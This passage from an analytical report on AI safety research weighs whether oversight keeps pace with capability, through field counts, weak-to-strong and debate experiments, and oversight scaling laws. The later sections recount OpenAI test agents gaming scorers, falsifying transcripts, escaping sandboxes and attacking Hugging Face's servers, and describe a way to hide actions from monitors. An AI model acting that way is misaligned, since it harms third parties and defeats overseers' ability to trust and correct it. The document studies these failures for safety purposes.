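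METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

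In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. If a researcher spends half of a project's time working and half waiting for experiments, making the researcher 12 times as fast makes the project only 1.8 times as fast.

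Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This is an awkward precedent for international cooperation, because even a measurement of capability growth can apparently be too useful to rivals to share. METR could still publish its overall judgements, including some that were unwelcome to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

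### People and papers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the usual source for the headcount of the safety field. McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated the staff of each, and arrived at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, up from his 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. The total matches the 1,100 "AI safety researchers" that Goldstein cites, so nearly half of those people probably do not do technical research.

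The true number may be much higher. McAleese later acknowledged missing organisations that a reader pointed out. His list covers bodies that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations, according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, which also cites an estimate of "several thousand people" by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that includes researchers at universities and large AI companies. McAleese's figures show technical staff doubling in three years, but the field as a whole could have grown faster or slower if most safety researchers work outside the organisations he counted.

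*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, although one of the three had yet to take place in 2026. An AI model sorted the papers by topic using their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent. The number grew faster than the share because the conferences also grew.

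Little of this work is about supervising AI systems directly. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. There are 164 papers on scalable oversight (methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones), 53 on monitoring and 9 on control in the narrow sense. The last three topics make up about a tenth of the safety papers and 0.4 per cent of all papers. Research on other topics can also support human control, so the relevant share is higher than 0.4 per cent, though probably lower than 8.3 per cent.

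An older estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reported in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, put safety at 2 per cent of AI research. The difference between that figure and 8.3 per cent is not evidence of a fourfold rise, because the two counts measure different things. ETO draws on a far wider range of publications. Its *AI safety* credits Carnegie Mellon University alone with 646 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, more than a quarter of what the conference count found worldwide over a longer period. ETO also uses its own definition of AI safety. According to its *How we define AI safety tools*, it had to invent one because no accepted definition existed.

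Two Chinese organisations, Tsinghua University with 588 articles and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494, come next after Carnegie Mellon in ETO's count. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, keeps a narrower count of Chinese work on the safety of frontier models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 technical papers a month. Its 2026 report found that monthly output had risen by about 60 per cent from June 2025 to April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Practice lags behind research, since only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. A foreign government that wants to share research with China therefore has plenty of scientists to work with, but less assurance that Chinese companies will use the results.

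### Money

Public spending on testing is small and uneven. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US testing body, part of the Department of Commerce, at $15 million and that of the UK's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in the previous year, and British developers released one. The US body therefore has about $250,000 for each notable American model, if it spends nothing on foreign ones. China has no specialised central institute, so it has no equivalent budget.

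The United States builds the most models but spends about a sixth as much as Britain on examining them. This is roughly consistent with free riding, because the British institute also tests American models and the United States benefits from the results. But the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, which may explain the small budget just as well.

In October 2026, OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of agent use each used 23,000 dollars' worth of the company's own agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, three such researchers would use about 17 million dollars' worth over 250 working days, more than the entire budget of the US testing body. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but AI development also requires spending on salaries, data and computing power for training.

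Charitable funding is of the same order as the public budgets. Philanthropists gave 110 to 130 million dollars to AI safety in 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a secondary compilation. Most of the charitable support acknowledged in papers comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers in the conference count, while the next philanthropic funder appears in only 10. New organisations could change the totals quickly. Sequent, a non-profit that former researchers at the UK institute announced in June 2026, is seeking 100 to 150 million dollars, according to X-Risk Daily, which is about as much as philanthropists gave the whole field in 2024.

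Philanthropy and the two government budgets total 215 to 235 million dollars a year. This excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may well be more. The total is therefore a reasonable estimate of independent funding, but a poor estimate of worldwide spending on safety research.

### Why the growth rates cannot be subtracted

Converting each series into a doubling time makes the rates look comparable.

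| What is growing | Measured growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI can complete | About tenfold a year | 3.6 months |
| Working weeks on safety and alignment at OpenAI | 77% from January to September 2026 | 10 months |
| Safety papers at three conferences | From 9 to 999 a year, 2019–2026 | 12 months |
| Frontier safety papers in China | 60% in ten months | 15 months |
| Technical staff in safety organisations | From 300 to 600, 2022–2025 | 36 months |

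At the Chinese growth rate of 60 per cent in ten months, output doubles in 10 × log 2 / log 1.6 = 14.7 months. Even if task length doubles only every four months, it grows about thirteenfold in that time. The difference between the two rates is not a meaningful measure of how far control research is falling behind.

AI capability has no agreed scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. A rise in task length from one hour to two and a rise from 20 hours to 40 are both doublings, but the second adds 20 times as many hours. Nobody has shown that counting either doublings or added hours tracks how much harder a model becomes to control. Much the same progress can also look very different on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows a gain of some points where the time horizon shows task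 length growing about tenfold in a year.

Even with a perfect scale, people would still need to know how much safety research each step in capability requires. Suppose safety researchers solve 25 problems a month at first, their output doubles every 15 months, and task length doubles every four months. They solve about 400 problems in the first year. If each doubling of task length creates 100 new problems, 300 arise that year and the researchers stay ahead. If each doubling creates twice as many as the one before (100, then 200, then 400), 700 arise and the researchers fall behind, even though output and task length grow at the same rates as before.

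Papers also accumulate, so a field that published the same number every year would still know more each year. The figures in the table therefore cannot stand in for *r* and *c*, the rates at which methods of control and capability advance. The table does show that research effort has grown more slowly than one important measure of capability. Control has kept pace only if each doubling in task length requires less than a doubling of research effort.

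### What the counts leave out

A lot of safety work never appears in public. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, has observed that most AI research happens inside the leading companies, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of safety work in what the companies publish, but warns that it is doubtful how well this share reflects their actual effort. Companies have good commercial reasons to publish safety research and keep capability research private, which would make the published share too high. But they may also withhold safety research that would reveal what their models can do.

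OpenAI's 77 per cent increase is useful because it measures working time, whether or not the work is published. The company attributes the increase both to new staff and to researchers who moved from other work, and says that growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked another company's systems. Moving a researcher from capability to safety adds to safety research and takes away from capability research, and a company can do it in weeks. This suggests that the shortage of safety researchers is partly due to how companies choose to assign their existing staff. The figures are OpenAI's own, however, and it has an interest in showing that it responded to the incident.

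Counts also give a breakthrough and a trivial result the same weight. The conference count does not score how much each paper reduces serious risks, because AI models were bad at judging this and human judges were sometimes contradictory. Nor does a rising number of papers guarantee safer models. While the number of Chinese frontier safety papers was rising, Concordia AI's tests of frontier models for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved but that "loss-of-control safety stagnates", as a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, put it. New research can take a long time to reach finished models, so the papers may still improve safety later.

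Some of the growth in safety papers may only be relabelling. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, so most of the growth came from outside the specialist field. Many of these outside authors are presumably new to the subject. Others may be using newly fashionable terms for reliability or robustness work they would have done anyway. The number of papers doubles every year and the number of specialist staff every three years, which is consistent with either explanation.

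A newer problem with headcounts is that AI now does part of the work. A safety researcher using a team of AI agents may get far more done than one could in 2022, but each counts as one person. The extra output helps control catch up with capability only if AI speeds up control research more than capability research. When METR tested models' judgement in designing evaluations, they produced nothing that its staff could use, which is discouraging because designing evaluations is itself safety research. AI writes and debugs code well, which helps both kinds of research. But capability research also depends on judgement about which ideas to pursue, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom contributes by itself.

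## Experiments on weaker overseers supervising stronger systems

More safety research helps only if the methods it produces still work on more capable models. Chatbots are usually aligned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad, and this becomes difficult when a model does things its raters can't understand. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to judge whether the code does what they asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Training may then reward answers that look right even when they are wrong.

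Nobody can test oversight on the systems that worry researchers most, because those systems do not exist yet. Experimenters therefore substitute a weak AI model for the human overseer and a stronger model for the future system. People still know the right answers, so they can measure how much the weak overseer missed. The main doubt is whether a weak model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a person.

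### Training on a weaker model's labels

The best-known version of this design comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did the following:

1. They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a strong model on those labels.
3. They trained the same strong model on correct answers instead, to see the best it could do.

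The "performance gap recovered" is (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher). If the weak teacher gets 60 per cent of questions right, the strong model's ceiling is 90 per cent and the student reaches 75 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its teacher's performance and what it could achieve when trained on correct labels. A student that only copied its teacher would have recovered none of it. GPT-4 probably did better because it already had the relevant knowledge and the weak labels only had to draw it out. An extra training term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80 per cent. Results were much poorer when the student had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that training from human feedback depends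 on.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be too easy. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who were good at these tasks, and no such text exists for abilities beyond human level. Future models will also probably be good at imitating people, so they may copy a human teacher's errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a weak model's. The later theoretical paper *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective, and warns against training the student on weak labels for too long.

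### Debate

Another approach is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that the judge will recognise a false claim it would have missed alone once an opponent points it out. The proposal included a proof, noted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), that a judge with limited time can settle questions far too hard for it to answer unaided if both systems play optimally.

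Several experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes them as finding that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. But Kenton and colleagues, who ran one of the experiments in 2024, also found that weak AI judges failed when the capability gap became too large. AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes.

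More recent results cast doubt on using weak models as stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Its effect on weaker AI judges was mixed, and some became less accurate. Experiments with AI judges may therefore understate what human overseers can do with the same help. Still, the human judges were wrong more than four times in ten even after debate, which makes them a weak safeguard. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related topics, but the p-value for that difference is 1.0, so it provides no evidence for the claim.

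### Oversight as a contest

To find out how oversight changes as the gap widens, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat it as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They had 14 models play both roles and gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability:

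1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system it supervises has a 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent, chance of winning. The chance falls to 24 per cent when the overseer is 200 points behind. At 400 points behind it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent, and at 800 points it is 1 per cent.

Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. For each game, Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating a model's skill in each role to its general rating. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

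| Game | What the overseer must do | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

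If a game favoured neither side and skill rose point for point with general rating, the overseer would have the 9 per cent chance of winning a single contest across this gap that the formula gives. Its chances are better if the game favours it, or if extra capability raises its skill more than the opponent's.

One advantage of debate is that stronger judges did better but stronger debaters did not, presumably because both sides can use a better model's persuasive skill. Debate's high score is misleading, though, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. At a 400-point gap, the judge is barely better than chance.

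In Backdoor Code, the opponent gains more from capability than the overseer does, which is worrying because companies already want AI to review code. But the stronger models gained their advantage by producing more backdoors that worked, not by hiding them better, so the advantage could level off once nearly all of their backdoors work. In Wargames, capability helped the overseer and hardly helped the escaping AI, so the overseer's low success rate suggests that the story strongly favours escape.

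These percentages are extrapolations, because the 14 models' general ratings spanned only 274 points (1103 to 1377) and Engels and colleagues never observed a contest across a 400-point gap. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and they played villains because they were prompted to. The results are more useful for comparing types of oversight than for predicting how often people would catch a real system. They suggest that task design matters a great deal, and that some designs get easier for overseers as models improve.

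The estimates already allow for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. This is a common proposal for how people could oversee systems far more capable than themselves, but it does not always help. In a game that favours neither side, two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 per cent of the time. Both must succeed, so the overall chance is 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a single 400-point step. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the two steps together succeed 58 per cent of the time. Extra steps help only where overseers can already beat opponents of their own strength.

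Small risks also add up if each new generation of AI needs fresh oversight and one failure is permanent. With a 5 per cent chance of failure per generation, the chance of no failure drops below half after 14 generations.

### AI as the safety researcher

The field has few people to invent better methods of oversight, and the main reply is that AI can do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an early attempt to have AI work on the problem Burns and colleagues posed. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a stronger model. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about 18,000 dollars.

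The methods did not always transfer. The best one recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, while the second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents had also gamed the score. One stopped using the weak teacher and relied on the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

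Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, widened the test to ten failures. These include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with harmful requests that an attacker has disguised. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already reported success with an automated agent on a few such problems. Chen and colleagues put five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, on one failure at a time:

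1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then writes up a proposed method.
2. An AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains a small model with the method for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have dropped significantly.
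5. The agent sees the score and tries again, for up to 48 hours.

For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, against 20 per cent for the researchers. The agents cost about 4 dollars an hour each, and the researchers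 150.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could test a method, see its score and improve it, while the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about 5 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 13 points better than it was. The tests on unseen benchmarks make it unlikely that luck explains the improvements, but they leave the size of the agents' lead uncertain. The human ideas were also a weak comparison on three of the seven failures, where none both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities.

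The study supports the narrower but still important conclusion that once people have built good benchmarks for a failure, AI can search for fixes far more cheaply than they can. AI may not even need their suggestions, since 30 runs that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 that did not. The paper's title reflects the narrower claim by dropping "reliably" from the title of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and adding "well-characterized".

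In another experiment, Chen and colleagues came closer to testing how a weaker system supervises a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit, and Anthropic's training must address far more than ten failures. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger gaps.

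### Research without a score to chase

The same model did badly when it had to work without benchmarks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

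The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. Their opening hypotheses resembled the original authors' early ideas. But the agents made poor decisions about what to do next. One set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same faults human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

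Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. However, a repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same faults, and larger studies have found similar ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 fields of computer science and found poorly planned experiments and some fabricated results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which analyses 800 runs on 100 tasks, concludes that agents do not reliably check their write-ups against their findings. Developers have released stronger models since, so these weaknesses may already be smaller.

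Feedback probably explains most of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' success. Their agents could drop a bad idea within the hour because it scored low. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no score from which to learn that a dataset was too small to support a conclusion, or that they should respond to a failed test by designing a better one instead of weakening their claim.

This affects whether control can keep pace, because AI may speed up capability research more than safety research. Suppose that 80 per cent of capability work and 40 per cent of safety work has a clear score, and that AI makes those parts ten times as fast. Capability research would then go 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast. These shares are invented. Capability research also needs judgement, but its researchers can usually see from a benchmark whether a model has improved, while a safety researcher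 often has to infer from indirect signs how it would behave when the stakes are real. Chen and colleagues share this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, whereas some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days.

### Checking what the AI researchers produce

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that research done by AI systems could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to deceive them. Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about the next one. If people train an AI system to do research by approving work that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain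 will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. AI mistakes may not resemble human ones, reviewers may hurry because of the volume of work, and some arguments may eventually be beyond human understanding. Researchers in other sciences correct errors by trying things and seeing what fails, but in alignment the failure that exposes an error could be the release of a dangerous model.

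Individually sound studies can also mislead when people combine them. If ten papers each support the safety of a new model, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million, provided their errors are independent. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false, that chance is at least 5 per cent. The problem is worse if copies of one AI model write all ten papers.

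Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best involved cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4 per cent would not include any cheating that all its copies fail to recognise. For one person to check all 1,601 methods instead, at two hours each, would take about 80 working weeks.

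The objection also has limits. Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples of current models' errors, but they do not measure whether reviewers miss mistakes more often in AI research than in human research. They accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Not all safety research depends on hard judgements, either. For the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, people had to check the benchmarks and the winning methods, not every attempt. Anthropic similarly concludes from its earlier experiment that the bottleneck may move from having ideas to evaluating them.

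Scalable oversight is supposed to relieve that bottleneck, which makes the plan partly circular. People would need reliable oversight to trust AI research on hard questions, and they hope that AI research will supply that oversight. The plan could still work. Anthropic suggests using AI to improve weak-to-strong training on problems with clear answers, then using the improved methods to train AI on less clear ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can yet predict when skill on an easy task will carry over to a hard one. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier parts, but they have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues propose tests on questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot, or on finished research that a model has not seen.

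Countries could share such tests, and the benchmarks that automated researchers need, without sharing the models. They would also have a reason to repeat each other's work, even though discovering a safety method is mostly a best-shot problem. If one company's model both produced and checked a study, repeating it with another developer's model could expose errors the first model missed. It would not expose all of them, because models trained on much of the same text probably make some of the same mistakes.

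## What incidents and field data show about human oversight

Experiments on oversight have to use stand-ins for future systems, but some companies have already lost control of agents they were testing. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face without being told to. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for the METR investigation.

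### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. Each agent had to work alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity that followed came from an unreleased research model, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

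1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software service that the agents shared. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board.
2. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.
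3. Some agents reached the internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials of Hugging Face users that were already public, and posted them on the board.
4. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The damage was fairly small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

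Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. One noted that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Others called the attack unethical and left. Training had evidently taught the models something about the limits, but for hundreds of agents, the task and messages from their peers outweighed it.

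### How long people took to notice

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes signs of trouble that began two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents | Did not notice |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team saw this and the message board |
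| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | Had overloaded the shared service | Took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research network | Received an alert and began to investigate |
| 20 July | | Linked the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company |
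| 25 July | | Stopped all training and use of the research model |

METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates rest on OpenAI's account. They reflect poorly on OpenAI, which makes them more believable. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came eight days after the attack began, and it concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network. By then Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and announced it without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

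California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. OpenAI says its own alert came first and Hugging Face's records then helped confirm the link.

Detection technology was only part of the problem. People had seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know about it or did not grasp what it meant. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs should have triggered a response. The case weakens the hope that sharing findings between countries will be enough, since this finding did not get from one team to another inside a single company. Whoever receives a warning also needs the authority to stop something and a rule for when to do so.

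OpenAI has since written such a rule. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new arrangements were in place on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, OpenAI had cut detection from days to minutes, but most of the delay now came from the human decision, and agents that can exchange a thousand messages in an evening can do a lot in two hours.

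### Why the agents did it

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the flags. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Under either explanation, the attack was reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by means its developers did not intend. The attack was also unnecessary, since OpenAI had never installed the check the agents were trying to get past and they could simply have submitted the flags.

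Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, though some of these may have been merely very hard. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents had no good way to give up, and their ideas became riskier the longer they reasoned.

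Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and that training had reinforced this. In an Anthropic experiment, a model repeatedly rewarded for exploiting known loopholes also became more willing to break rules in new simulations, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*.

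According to the same article, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors observed that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing score whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating. Suppose that success is worth 1, that cheating goes undetected with probability *p*, and that an agent caught cheating loses *k*. Cheating then has a positive expected value whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*k*. With no penalty, this is true if there is any chance of going undetected. If one attempt in five goes undetected, a penalty above 0.25 removes the incentive, but if four in five do, the penalty has to be above 4. A penalty that works on today's model may therefore be too weak for a later one that is better at hiding its cheating.

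OpenAI now rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. Other developers could do the same without access to OpenAI's models, and they probably should, because nobody has suggested that only OpenAI's tests include impossible tasks.

### Watching thousands of agents at once

The July agents knew that they were in a test, and some had read the published paper about it, but they behaved worse because they treated everything around them as a means to a passing score. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about the scorer "metagaming". Safety researchers usually worry instead that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. After the incident, OpenAI built a new evaluation and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Behaviour in one setting is evidently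 a poor guide to behaviour in another, so the July incident does not show how ChatGPT behaves, nor does good behaviour in ChatGPT show that the underlying model is safe to test without safeguards.

The agents also expected someone to read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and did extensive research on how to alter them. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some false entries. The alterations it saw were all small, but overseers of AI agents rely mainly on transcripts, and even a few false entries make them less reliable.

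Reading the transcripts is also difficult. METR's team had about 1,300 of them, each extremely long, and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. If all three investigators had read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. Instead, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They were experts investigating a single incident after the fact. Financiarul explains that in ordinary training, companies run tens of thousands of exercises at once, and people can watch the scores rise without seeing what the models are learning to do to get them.

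Companies already use AI to oversee AI. AiNews reports that OpenAI used a monitor based on GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents and flag bad behaviour within 30 minutes. The monitor caught every incident that employees had reported, and others they had missed. This suggests that, at least at OpenAI, human vigilance alone had already fallen behind and that humans did better with AI monitors.

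No such monitor was running during the July tests. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of exactly these behaviours. A different kind of attack would be a fairer test. METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses they found that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

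People still have to review what a good monitor flags, and that work grows with the number of agents. If a monitor reviews ten million runs and wrongly flags one in a thousand, someone has to look at 10,000 false alarms. At 30 minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. The error rate is invented, but as companies run more agents they will need monitors that make fewer mistakes, more reviewers, or systems that shut agents down without human approval. OpenAI's stated goal for severe cases is fully autonomous shutdown, which would solve the two-hour problem but take people out of the decision.

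### What the pauses are evidence of

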